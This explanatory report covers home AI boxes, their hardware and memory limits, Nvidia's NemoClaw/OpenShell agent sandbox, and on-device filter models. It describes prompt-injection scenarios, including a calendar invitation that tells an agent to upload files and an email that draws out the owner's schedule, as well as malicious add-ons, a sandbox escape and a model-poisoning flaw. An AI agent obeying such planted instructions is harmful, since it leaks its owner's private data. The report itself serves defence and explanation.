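# Home AI boxes and whether safety guardrails can be built into personal devices

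## What a home AI box is and what a guardrail on one could do

A home AI box is a computer that someone buys or sets up mainly to run AI models in a home or small office, without sending requests to a cloud service. Most people use AI by typing a question that is sent to a data centre, where a company's computers work out the answer and send it back. A home AI box works out the answer itself. Its drive stores the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds.

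These machines run *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, use and change. Examples include many of Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT OSS. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stay on those companies' servers.

A company that offers AI from its servers adds *guardrails*, which are measures that limit what the system will say or do. Some of these carry over easily to a home box, but others work only because the company runs the computer. A home box is run by its *owner*, the person who has physical possession of the device and administrator rights on it. The usefulness of a guardrail there depends mostly on whether the owner wants it.

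### What is on sale in late 2026

Nvidia's DGX Spark, released in October 2025, set the pattern for home AI boxes. It is 15 centimetres square and 5 high, and NVIDIA's *DGX Spark Available October 15* lists 128 GB of memory, shared between the main processor and the graphics processor. Nvidia had announced it nine months earlier at $3,000, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review*. Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, gives the launch price as $3,999 and the October 2026 price of the same machine as $6,995. Nvidia responded to the rise with a 64 GB version, which partners such as Dell sell from $4,999. HardverFokusz.hu's *Érkezik az Nvidia olcsóbb DGX Spark platformja* (2026) puts 128 GB machines from all makers at $7,000 to $9,000. Clark (2026), in *Nvidia’s DGX Spark has a match from Dell, minus the markup*, described the Spark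 as very hard to find and pointed buyers to a Dell with the same chip for $1,000 less.

AMD's competing box, the Ryzen AI Halo, reached shops in July 2026, when AMD (2026) named the American chain Micro Center as its first retail partner. The 128 GB model cost $3,999 there, according to HotHardware's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Dev Kits Hit Retail With 128GB RAM*. In October AMD unveiled a 192 GB model starting at $7,299. Lilly (2026) describes it in *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495* as essentially a platform for developers.

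People also buy ordinary Apple desktops as home AI boxes. The Mac Studio starts at $2,499, or at $5,499 with the faster M5 Ultra chip and 96 GB of memory, and going up to 256 GB adds $4,000 (Tsai, 2026, *Mac Studio 2026*). Apple began shipping it on 22 September. The largest version, with 512 GB, followed in early November from $22,299, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that the new RTX Spark laptops, built around an Nvidia chip, can cost up to $6,000.

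These prices are mostly due to memory. Data centres compete for the same chips, and TechRadar estimates that Apple now charges about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte for the step to 512 GB as it did in 2025. Prices do not look likely to fall soon. *AMD CTO says high RAM prices ‘will free up more memory’* (Roach, 2026) reports that on 2 December AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, forecast falling revenue from PC chips over the coming year but saw a benefit in the memory this would free for servers.

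Most of the AI boxes that start-ups are marketing to families have not shipped yet. Panda's *The World's First Personal AI Computer* describes an orange tower that stands next to the router and serves up to 25 phones and computers at once. Panda takes a refundable $100 deposit now, will charge the remaining $2,897 before delivery, and plans to ship a first run of 1,000 from December 2027. It lists 3 TB of storage but does not give the memory size or name an AI model. $2,997 does not buy much memory at 2026 prices, so either the box will run fairly small models or Panda is betting that memory will get cheaper.

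Acrab, a start-up backed by the battery maker CATL, unveiled a mini PC called the Agent Box in August. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Agent Box packs surprising AI muscle into a compact mini PC* that Acrab claims the device matches the DGX Spark's performance at a fifth of the price, or about $1,000. Given what memory alone costs, that claim needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

### Why memory decides what runs

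A language model produces its answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The processor has to read weights from memory for every token. When the weights do not all fit in memory, the machine must fetch some of them from its drive, which is far slower.

Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits while they train a model. *Quantization* means storing weights with fewer bits each, so that the model fits in less memory at some cost in quality. Take a model with 120 billion weights at 4 bits:

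120 billion × 4 bits = 480 billion bits = 60 billion bytes = 60 GB

At 16 bits the same model would need 240 GB, and of the machines above, only the largest Macs could hold it. At 4 bits it fits easily in 128 GB. According to a footnote in AMD's *Go From Idea to Workflow in Minutes*, the company compared its Halo with the Spark, each with 128 GB, using two models of about this size, GPT OSS 120B and Qwen 3.5 122B.

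In practice, a 4-bit model needs somewhat more memory than half a byte per weight. The research organisation Epoch AI adds up the weights, a cache that holds the conversation so far, and software overhead. It counts 0.54 bytes per weight for a typical 4-bit model, which raises 60 GB to 65 GB. It allows about 6.6 GB of cache for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and about 15 GB for one of 20,000, plus 2 GB for overhead.

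The cheaper Spark's 64 GB is too little for a 120-billion-weight model once the cache and the operating system are counted. The buyer can link two of the 64 GB machines (Nvidia supports up to four, according to NVIDIA's *DGX Spark*), but two cost about $10,000, while one machine with 128 GB costs $7,000. A commentator in GamesBeat's *AMD launches new Ryzen processors and Ryzen AI Halo dev platform* said of AMD's move to 192 GB that the processors had improved a little but the added memory was the main advance, because memory determines which models fit.

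Memory also limits speed through its *bandwidth*, the amount of data the processor can read from it per second. The Spark's bandwidth is 273 GB per second, according to HardverFokusz.hu's figure for the 64 GB version. If the machine has to read 60 GB for each token, it can produce at most 273 ÷ 60, or about 4.6, tokens per second. That is about as fast as a person reads, but very slow for a model that writes pages of reasoning before it answers.

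Many newer models don't have to read every weight for each token. A *sparse* model (engineers say "mixture of experts") keeps all its weights in memory but uses only a small fraction of them for each token, whereas a *dense* model uses them all. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, for instance, has 35 billion weights and uses 3 billion per token. The table shows the Spark's bandwidth divided by the amount of data each kind of model must read per token, at exactly 4 bits per weight.

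| Model | Weights in memory | Read for each token | Upper limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 billion weights, all used | 60 GB | 60 GB | 4.6 tokens per second |
| 120 billion weights, 5 billion used | 60 GB | 2.5 GB | 109 tokens per second |
| 27 billion weights, all used | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 20 tokens per second |
| 35 billion weights, 3 billion used | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 182 tokens per second |
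| 235 billion weights, 22 billion used | 117.5 GB | 11 GB | 25 tokens per second |

Real speeds are lower because the machine also has to read the cache and do the arithmetic. Some software raises the limit by drafting several tokens ahead and checking them in one pass. The last row matches a Qwen model from 2025. At Epoch AI's 0.54 bytes per weight, that model needs 127 of the 128 GB before the conversation starts.

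Home AI boxes have plenty of fairly slow memory, which suits large sparse models. A gaming graphics card has faster memory but much less of it. HotHardware's reviewer found that the Spark holds more than any consumer card but does not replace one for smaller models. Cheap machines can also run large sparse models, though not well. Federico Viticci, whom Tsai quotes, gives a speed of about 17 tokens per second for the 35-billion-weight Qwen on a basic Mac mini with 16 GB of memory, which is too little to hold the model's weights at 4 bits each.

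### How far home models trail the cloud

A guardrail on a home box matters more if the model on it is strong. Epoch AI measures model strength with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

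The average is based on a few months of releases and on scores with wide margins of error. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 152 (range 148 to 159). GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 158 (range 155 to 166). Because the ranges overlap, the true gap between the two models could be small, or twice the six-point gap in their scores. Models that their makers keep in-house get no score, which would make the gap to the real frontier larger. The index also includes open-weight models too big for a 128 GB box.

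An older Epoch AI measurement used hardware closer to what people have at home. In August 2025, Epoch looked at models that fit on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory that then cost under $2,500. It set the limit for that card at about 40 billion weights, drew one trend line through the best scores of models under the limit and another through the best scores of any model, and measured the time lag between the lines. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions; 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning; 6.3 months on a composite index from the firm Artificial Analysis; and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

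Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The larger gap on LM Arena is consistent with this. For home AI boxes, though, Epoch's method also pushes the estimate too high, because it counted only models whose full weights fit on the card. This disadvantages sparse models, which a 128 GB box runs best. The newest closed model in the comparison is GPT-5, and models and hardware prices have both changed several times since.

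The evidence for autumn 2026 consists of impressions rather than measurements. Ackerman wrote in October that Qwen 3.8 falls short of the best cloud models and mainstream ones like Anthropic's Opus, but comes fairly close on the everyday tasks most people use AI for. In August, Nvidia called the 27-billion-weight version "frontier quality", though the company sells the cards the model runs on.

If the measured lags still roughly hold, a good home box can run models about as capable as the best cloud models of four months to a year earlier. A cloud provider's refusals alone therefore give only temporary protection. If a provider stops its best model from helping with a dangerous task, a model of similar ability may be running on someone's home box within about a year, with only the safeguards that its developer trained into it and its owner has left in place.

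### Why people buy one

Privacy is the most commonly cited reason to have a home AI box. Ackerman calls it the real selling point for many people, because their data never leaves the machine and no company trains its next model on it. NVIDIA promotes the same benefit to programmers with confidential code. A box also works without an internet connection.

The savings depend heavily on how much someone uses AI. The hardware writer Hassan Mujtaba calculated that a $3,999 Halo pays for itself in six months if it replaces cloud services costing more than $25,000 over three years. Some people do run up bills of that kind. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Ditching the cloud for local AI*, describes using two mini PCs to process millions of tokens a day and avoid the fees. Ackerman puts ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $200 a month. Not counting electricity, a $6,995 Spark would take 35 months to pay off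 if it replaced a $200 subscription and 29 years if it replaced a $20 one.

Sellers also advertise control, since the maker of a cloud model decides which requests it declines. Panda lists "a few companies deciding what everyone's AI can do" among the worries its box removes, and its comparison with cloud AI lists "You" as the one who controls the device. The slogan on AMD's product page for the Halo is "Your Stack. Your Rules." These advertisements show what sellers think buyers want, which is weaker evidence than knowing why people bought. Still, a *vendor* (the company that sells the device or the software that comes with it) has a commercial reason not to add guardrails that the owner cannot remove, because they would take away control it advertised.

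### Where a guardrail sits and whom it restrains

A guardrail can be built into the model's weights, the software around the model, or the hardware. The developer can train the model to decline certain requests, and that training is part of the weights on every machine that runs them. Software around the model can, for example, check each answer before it reaches the screen or limit which folders the model may open. A chip can block any software that lacks the vendor's digital signature from starting. An owner can replace the weights by downloading another set, and can change software settings with an administrator password. Hardware is harder to alter, so it needs the most planning before the sale.

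To understand a guardrail, one needs to know whom it restrains as well as where it sits. One example task is email, which Panda promises its box will handle. The customer asks the box to reply and then checks what it sent. A model that uses tools to carry out tasks like this is an *agent*. Ackerman thinks the software that turns models into agents may matter more than the model itself.

Guardrails on a home AI box differ in whom or what they restrain. A rule that the agent must ask before sending anything would restrain the agent itself, for example if it misread a message and tried to send a customer's bank details to the wrong person. Other guardrails would have to stop an outsider, such as a stranger who hides instructions in an email in the hope that the agent will obey them and forward the whole inbox. A parent may also want a filter for a twelve-year-old in the household who asks the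 box for something unsuitable. (Panda advertises help with a child's homework and mentions no filter or parental controls.) The owner might set the agent to writing thousands of fraudulent emails, and any guardrail against that has to restrain the person who holds the administrator password.

In the first three situations the owner wants the guardrail to work. The owner loses money or privacy when it fails, and so has reason to install it, keep it up to date and leave it on. Administrator rights make it stronger, because neither the child nor the stranger has them. Nvidia's NemoClaw, which holds an agent to rules that the owner sets, relies on this arrangement. If the owner is a fraudster, however, they can use the same rights to turn the guardrail off. A filter that works well against a child gives no protection against a parent who knows the password, so whether it works depends on whom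 it is meant to stop.

In an office, the owner and the user of a box are different people. AMD and the networking company Cisco announced in 2026 that they would put Cisco's security and monitoring tools around Halo boxes in businesses. An employee using one of these boxes is in the same position as the child, because the employer owns the machine and can keep the rules in force.

### What a cloud provider can do that a seller cannot

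When a customer misuses its model, a cloud provider can refuse the request, log it to look for patterns later, and suspend the account. It can also fix a flaw in a safeguard for every customer overnight. The provider can do all of this because each request passes through computers it runs.

After selling an offline box, the seller cannot refuse or log requests, because none reach it, and cannot cut off the buyer by suspending an account, because the buyer does not need one. If someone uses the box to plan a crime, the seller will probably never hear of it. A developer also cannot recall open weights once people have copies. It can publish a better version, but owners can keep running the old one.

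Few boxes will be offline all the time, and a connection gives companies some of that control back. Nvidia could offer an improved filter through the Spark's control panel, which can apply updates, though owners could choose not to install it. Panda plans a "Live" mode that will let owners reach their box from another country through the company's own app. Nvidia also describes a hybrid set-up in which software called a router keeps email and other sensitive work on the Spark and sends general reasoning to a frontier model in the cloud. The owner decides which requests go to the cloud. The cloud provider can refuse or log those requests and suspend accounts as usual, but it has no control over requests that stay on the Spark.

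A vendor that wants a guardrail to last on an offline machine therefore has to build it in before the box ships, through the choice of model, the bundled software, or limits on what the chip can run.

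## Nvidia's NemoClaw: rules an owner sets for an agent

In March 2026 Nvidia released NemoClaw, free software that confines an AI agent to the files, programs and internet addresses its owner has approved. It was a response to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025.

OpenClaw connects a language model to the owner's files, online accounts and command line (the text window where a user can run any program on the computer). The owner can send it jobs from a chat app. NVIDIA calls such agents "claws". They remember earlier sessions, start other agents to help, write new code when they lack a skill, and keep working when nobody is at the keyboard.

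On 31 January 2026, Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines, found 21,639 OpenClaw installations reachable from the public internet. Some may have required a password, but strangers could at least try to get in. In February, the security firm Koi Security reported on 2,857 add-ons from ClawHub, the store where OpenClaw users download new skills, and judged 341 of them, about one in eight, to be malicious. Both counts predate NemoClaw, so they describe the problem Nvidia was responding to and may not match conditions in late 2026.

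An agent can also do harm without a malicious add-on. It reads emails, web pages and documents, and anyone who can get it to read their text can try to give it orders. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. NVIDIA warns that when an agent has working passwords, any prompt injection could leak them.

### What NemoClaw installs

NemoClaw is mostly a package that uses one command to install an agent, a set of starting rules, and OpenShell, the program that enforces the rules. NVIDIA's *Overview* lists the DGX Spark and PCs with Nvidia graphics cards among the machines NemoClaw runs on. By October, NemoClaw supported two more agents besides OpenClaw, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's NemoClaw Blueprints Support Three AI Agent Harnesses* (2026). People can also use OpenShell without NemoClaw to contain coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

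OpenShell runs the agent inside an enclosed environment called a *sandbox*. When the owner creates a sandbox, OpenShell sets which folders the agent may read and which it may also change. The agent cannot open anything else. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these limits through a feature called Landlock. Programs have to go through the kernel to open a file, so the agent cannot get around the limits by using a different program. The agent also runs under a user account without administrator rights. To change any of these settings, the owner has to delete the sandbox and create a new one.

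OpenShell's *policy engine* also decides which internet connections to allow. Nearly all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a go-between program outside the agent. For each connection, the proxy gives the policy engine the destination and the name of the program trying to connect. The engine allows the connection only if both appear in the same entry of the owner's policy. For web services, the owner can also specify which types of request the agent may make and to which pages, for example to let it read a site but not post to it. The owner can change these network rules while the agent is running.

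The agent also gets placeholders instead of the owner's real passwords. NVIDIA says OpenShell swaps in the real ones only for connections to approved addresses.

Requests to the AI model take a separate route. The agent sends them all to one internal address, and OpenShell passes each one to a model on the machine or to a cloud model such as Claude or GPT. Nvidia's *privacy router* chooses between them according to the owner's policy on what may leave the device. Nvidia's announcement does not explain how the router recognises sensitive material, so an owner who needs certainty should allow only local models. NemoClaw also has an experimental router that does not protect privacy; Nvidia designed it to pick the cheapest model likely to answer a query correctly.

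Out of the box, NemoClaw blocks every internet address except a short baseline list. During installation the owner picks one of three tiers, which NVIDIA's *Network Policies* sets out:

| Tier | What the agent can reach beyond the baseline |
|---|---|
| Restricted | Nothing, unless the owner adds it |
| Balanced (the default) | Four download sites for software and AI models, plus a web search service if the owner has chosen one |
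| Open | All of the above, plus weather and reference sites, Slack, Discord, Telegram, WeChat, WhatsApp, Jira and Outlook |

The baseline list includes ClawHub, so a malicious add-on can still reach an agent in the Restricted tier. The sandbox then limits the files and addresses the add-on can access.

### Why the checks run outside the agent

An owner could write "never send my files to anyone" in the agent's prompt, and the model would usually comply. But everything else the model reads also affects what it does, including an email written to override that instruction. An agent that can rewrite its own tools might also alter the settings that hold its guardrails. NVIDIA describes an agent that holds its own guardrails as a process "policing itself".

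OpenShell's checks are ordinary code in a separate process. The kernel checks folders against a list, and the policy engine does the same with addresses. Text in an email cannot change the result of either check, because neither one interprets the email. Even if a prompt injection takes full control of the agent, the agent cannot open a folder the owner left off the list. NVIDIA compares this to browser tabs, where a web page in one tab cannot read the bank statement in another, whatever code the page contains.

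These checks are also easier to test than a model's own refusals, which may change when someone rewords a request. Barkley (2026), in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*, describes the controls as deterministic, which means that the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer. An owner can try a forbidden connection once, see it fail, and expect it to keep failing unless the policy changes.

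Nvidia also argues that earlier tools let people have only two of safety, capability and autonomy. An agent that stops for approval at every step can be safe and capable, but somebody has to stay with it. OpenShell lets the owner set many of the permissions in advance. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) gives the example of a developer who lets a coding agent edit and test freely in one project while the rest of the machine stays off limits. This eases the trade-off but doesn't remove it, because an agent with access to one folder can do less than an agent with access to all of them, and the owner has to work out in advance which folder it needs.

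### A policy for a calendar assistant

Suppose an owner wants an assistant that reads her calendar every morning and emails her a summary of the day. It needs one folder and one mail server. The main part of the policy, in the format that NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes, could look like this:

```yaml
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /calendar]
  read_write: [/sandbox, /tmp]

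landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement

network_policies:
  send_mail:
    name: send-mail
    endpoints:
      - host: mail.example.com
        port: 465
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/msmtp
```

The first three folders hold system files that most programs need, and `/sandbox` and `/tmp` are the agent's working space. The program `msmtp` sends email. The line `hard_requirement` prevents the sandbox from starting if Linux cannot fully enforce the folder rules. NemoClaw's default is less strict. If a listed folder doesn't exist, OpenShell skips it with a warning and applies the other rules.

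At seven in the morning the agent opens Monday's calendar file. `/calendar` is on the read-only list, so the kernel lets the agent read the file but would not let it delete an appointment. The agent writes its summary and starts `msmtp`, which tries to connect to mail.example.com. The proxy passes the address, the port and the program's name to the policy engine. All three match the `send_mail` entry, so the proxy allows the connection. It does not inspect the email, because OpenShell can only inspect certain kinds of web traffic.

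Suppose one of Monday's appointments is an invitation from a stranger, containing a hidden instruction to upload the whole calendar to files.example.net. The agent follows it and starts `curl`, a common program for transferring files. The policy engine finds no entry for that address, the proxy blocks the connection, and OpenShell logs the address, the port, the program and the reason. A connection from `curl` to the mail server would fail too, because the entry for that server allows only `msmtp`. If the instruction had been to upload the owner's tax returns, the kernel would have stopped the agent from opening them.

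The owner can also watch a screen that shows each connection NemoClaw blocks, and approve or deny it there. An approved address stays open for the rest of the session. The protection then depends on her noticing, for example, that a calendar assistant has no reason to connect to files.example.net. Someone who gets many of these requests, most of them harmless, may start approving them without reading them.

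### When the agent asks for more access

OpenShell has a more formal way for an agent to request access, called the policy advisor, which is off by default. Nvidia's *Use Policy Advisor* describes the procedure. For the calendar assistant, it might begin when the agent tries to fetch public holidays from holidays.example.org to add to its summaries.

1. OpenShell refuses the connection, because the policy has no entry for that address.
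2. The agent looks up the refusal in a log and drafts a new rule. The rule would let `curl` read pages under `/2027` on that site and do nothing else there.
3. The agent submits the draft through an address that exists only inside the sandbox. OpenShell stores it as pending, and the policy stays as it was.
4. The owner reviews the draft from outside the sandbox. She sees the program, the site, the type of request and the pages, along with the agent's reason for asking.
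5. If she approves, the rule takes effect without a restart and the agent tries again. If she rejects it, she can give a reason, and the agent can use that to draft a narrower rule.

In Nvidia's guide, the owner approves the rule, and the agent's reason is background. This is the right approach because an agent following a stranger's orders could give a plausible reason but cannot hide the address it is trying to reach.

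The procedure covers only network rules, so the agent cannot use it to ask for the tax folder. Approving a web address doesn't give the agent access to other devices in the home, such as a network drive with the family's photos, because OpenShell blocks private addresses until the owner lists them separately.

Revoking access can take longer than granting it. If the owner deletes the `send_mail` entry while `msmtp` is connected, that connection continues, and the new policy applies only to later ones. To cut the agent off immediately, she would have to stop the sandbox.

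### What an approved connection still allows

The calendar assistant is easy to confine because it does so little. Suppose the owner now lets it read her incoming mail and write replies. A stranger emails to ask for her appointments for the week, and the agent replies with them. The reply passes every check because the policy allows `msmtp` and mail.example.com, so the stranger learns when she will be out of the house.

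The main weakness of sandboxing as a guardrail for agents is that data can leak through any address the owner allows. Nvidia warns of this in its security guide for NemoClaw. The risk applies to any service that accepts data from the agent, as most useful services do.

Narrower rules reduce the risk. Nvidia's documentation includes a policy for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The policy lets an agent change anything in one project, only create and edit issue reports in a second, and only read everything else. An agent under that policy could still leak a secret in an issue report but could not delete the second project. For some services, the rules can also block particular operations, such as deleting a project.

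Email is harder to control because OpenShell's standard web rules check only the type of request and the page it goes to, while a web-based mail service usually receives the recipient and the text inside the request. The rules would not distinguish a reply to a colleague from a reply to a thief. The owner could approve each message before it goes out, which would catch the bad reply if she read it carefully, but she would have to supervise the agent again. She could also give the agent its own mail account, with little in it worth stealing. A filter model that reads the outgoing text might catch some leaks, but it would also make some mistakes.

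### How mature the software is

OpenShell was still changing quickly in late 2026. NVIDIA's product page, *NemoClaw for OpenClaw*, described both programs as an "early preview" in mid-2026. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* lists version 0.1.7, released on 3 November, with a change to the log format that can break older set-ups. The previous version, released a week earlier, was the first in which OpenShell's gateway, the component that manages the sandboxes, will not start unless the owner has configured a way to check who is connecting. That is a basic precaution for security software, and it was added late. Some features are also unfinished. The policy format has a setting for database traffic, but OpenShell can so far only log that traffic, not usefully block it.

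Companies are adopting OpenShell anyway, and Barkley reports that hundreds of organisations have used it. On 10 November Nvidia announced that it was giving the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used open-source software. OpenShell enters at the foundation's "Sandbox" level, which is for early-stage projects. In December Nvidia named IBM, Palantir, Databricks and Perplexity among the adopters. Perplexity's case is closest to home use. According to Delgado, the company was about to add OpenShell, as a beta feature, to the Windows version of an agent that runs on the user's own computer.

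### The flaws of August 2026

On 25 August 2026, about five months after the release, Nvidia published a security bulletin covering 18 flaws in NemoClaw and OpenShell, along with updates to fix them. SecurityWeek's *Adobe and Nvidia Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that two were critical and twelve were of high severity. The Japanese news site Security NEXT, in *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026), breaks down the six in OpenShell, and subtraction gives the rest:

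| Software | Critical | High | Lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| NemoClaw | 0 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Both | 2 | 12 | 4 | 18 |

Both critical flaws scored 9.9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. One allowed an escape from the sandbox, and the other concerned how OpenShell sets up new sandboxes. A high-severity flaw in the Linux version let some web requests bypass the owner's rules. NIST's *CVE-2026-65091 Detail* (2026) describes another, in which a malicious gateway could run its own commands.

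The sandbox escape matters most because it undercuts Nvidia's central claim that an agent cannot override its limits even after an attacker has taken it over. That claim is true only if OpenShell's code has no serious mistakes. Instructions in a prompt are still a much weaker barrier, since anyone who can write a persuasive email can attack them, whereas a sandbox escape requires a specific bug that the vendor can fix. But owners who gave their agents access to more sensitive accounts because they trusted the sandbox were taking a bigger risk than they knew.

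One NemoClaw flaw let an attacker alter the model an agent was using, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo*. The flaw affected the software that runs the model, and that software sits outside the sandbox. The agent would stay within its permitted folders and addresses, but its decisions would come from the altered model. Nvidia rated the flaw's severity 8.1, and it affected NemoClaw for Linux up to version 0.0.25.

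Eighteen flaws is a lot for one bulletin, but the number alone doesn't prove that the software is unusually bad. People tend to find many bugs in new software that is widely inspected, and open code is easier to inspect. Cybersecurity Help's *Information disclosure in NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) listed at least one earlier problem in May, a medium-severity leak of system information with a patch available. Nvidia also fixed five flaws in the DGX Spark itself on the same day in August, three of them high-severity.

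The fixes protect only the home users who install them. The Canadian Cyber Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) encouraged users to apply the updates, but an owner who set up NemoClaw in the spring and hasn't touched it since is probably still running the version with the flaws.

### Whom the rules protect

NemoClaw protects the owner from the agent and from outsiders who try to work through the agent. It does this better than a prompt can, provided the owner keeps the software up to date and does not approve every request. It gives little protection to a child who shares the box, because its rules cover folders, programs and network addresses but do not cover the content of the model's answers.

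NemoClaw does not protect against misuse by its owner, and Nvidia did not design it to. Nvidia's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* says that owners can adjust every control, but warns that each change alters the risk. An owner who wants to send thousands of fraudulent emails can add a mail server to the policy in one line, choose the Open tier, or run OpenClaw without NemoClaw. If the model writes the emails, the sandbox will not block them because of their wording.

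In an office, an administrator can hold employees to the rules by setting one global policy for every sandbox. OpenShell then rejects changes to individual sandboxes until someone removes the global policy.

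## Filters that check text on the device

NemoClaw does not check the content of answers, so keeping unsuitable text from a child requires another tool. The usual one is a *filter model*, a separate AI model that reads requests or answers and flags those that break a policy.

Filters differ in who writes the policy they apply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, applies a policy that the owner writes. Apple sets the policy for the model in its operating systems, and neither the owner nor an app developer can change it.

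### A policy the owner writes

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 20b and 120b, named for their approximate number of weights in billions. The model takes a policy in ordinary language and the text to judge. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it returns a conclusion about the text and the reasoning that led to it. An owner who dislikes the results can edit the policy without retraining the model.

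OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens with instructions, definitions, criteria and examples close to the borderline. It advises against words like "usually", which leave the model to guess. A parent's policy for a twelve-year-old could begin like this:

```
# Alcohol and tobacco policy

INSTRUCTIONS
Return only 1 (violates) or 0 (safe).

DEFINITIONS
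Restricted goods: alcohol, cigarettes, vapes.

VIOLATES (1)
Helps a child buy, make or hide restricted goods.

SAFE (0)
Explains their history, health effects or laws.

EXAMPLES
"What does alcohol do to the liver?"       0
"Why did Prohibition fail?"                0
"Which shops sell vapes without asking?"   1
"How do I hide the smell of smoke?"        1
```

Suppose the child asks about Prohibition for a history essay. The chat software sends the question to the filter along with the policy, gets a 0, and passes the question to the main model. It checks the answer the same way before showing it. If the filter returns a 1, the software does whatever the parent has chosen, such as withholding the answer or sending her an alert. The filter only supplies the label, so someone has to set up the software that acts on it.

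Parents can also start from a ready-made policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced policies on graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI wrote them for app developers, with advice from the child-safety group Common Sense Media and others, and says they are a starting point and do not guarantee a teenager's safety.

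The 20b version fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. A 128 GB home box can hold it alongside a main model of 120 billion weights, which takes about 65 GB. The 120b filter needs about as much memory as the main model, so the two together would fill the box and leave no memory for a conversation.

Filtering also takes time. The 20b version uses 3.6 billion of its weights for each token, or 1.8 GB at 4 bits per weight. At the DGX Spark's memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second, it can produce at most about 150 tokens per second. If it writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, each check takes at least two seconds, and the main model shares that bandwidth. The owner can shorten the wait by setting the reasoning effort to low.

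### Fixed categories and the filters of 2026

Most earlier filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, have a fixed list of categories, for example violence or hate speech. Their developers train them on many texts that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. They don't give the filter the written policy behind the labels, so it learns the policy only from the examples. Changing the policy means training the filter again, which few households could do.

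Fixed filters are faster because they usually answer without writing out reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard at the task the filter was trained for. But a fixed filter gives the same label whoever is asking. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, point out that text suitable for a cybersecurity research tool could do harm on a mental health site.

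Shieldstral is a filter that answers one yes-or-no question written by the owner, such as whether a text promotes violence. It has 3 billion weights and produces a single token instead of a chain of reasoning. In its developers' tests, it matched the 20-billion-weight gpt-oss-safeguard on general safety, where both scored 84.9%, and scored slightly lower on unfamiliar policies, at 91.3% against 94.1%. It also gives a score between 0 and 1, so an owner who gets too many alarms can raise the threshold.

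Nvidia's newest filter, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), has 4 billion weights and uses Nvidia's categories unless the owner supplies a policy. It can reason before it answers, but this doesn't always help. In a test with policies for different professions, reasoning raised its score for game development from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered its score for film production from 0.86 to 0.73. YuFeng-XGuard also accepts custom categories, and *TRACE* (2026), a paper that benchmarks filters, lists a version with only 0.6 billion weights.

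| Filter | Year | Weights | Who sets the policy | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | Vendor | 24 GB |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6 to 8 billion | Vendor | 1.2 to 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 2025 | 21 billion | Owner | Fits in 16 GB |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 2026 | 4 billion | Either | 8 GB |
| Shieldstral | 2026 | 3 billion | Owner | 6 GB |
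| HaloGuard 2.0 | 2026 | 0.8 billion | Vendor | 1.6 GB |

The memory figures assume 16 bits per weight, except the one for gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes from OpenAI. Any filter in the table would fit on a 128 GB home box next to a main model of 120 billion weights.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a filter from the company Astroware AI that was trained to score every token as it appears, so that chat software can cut an answer off partway through. Such software normally shows an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that needs the complete answer either makes the reader wait or checks the text after the reader has seen it.

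The researchers' first filter judged the question and mostly ignored the answer. They tested it on pairs in which the same question had one safe and one unsafe answer, and it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. A parent could easily miss a flaw like this, because the filter would still react to alarming questions. Further training on 106,043 answers written to correct the flaw reduced false alarms by 38%.

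### How accurate the filters are

Researchers usually score filters by combining two measures. *Recall* is the share of real breaches that the filter catches, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are right. The combined score, called *F1*, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

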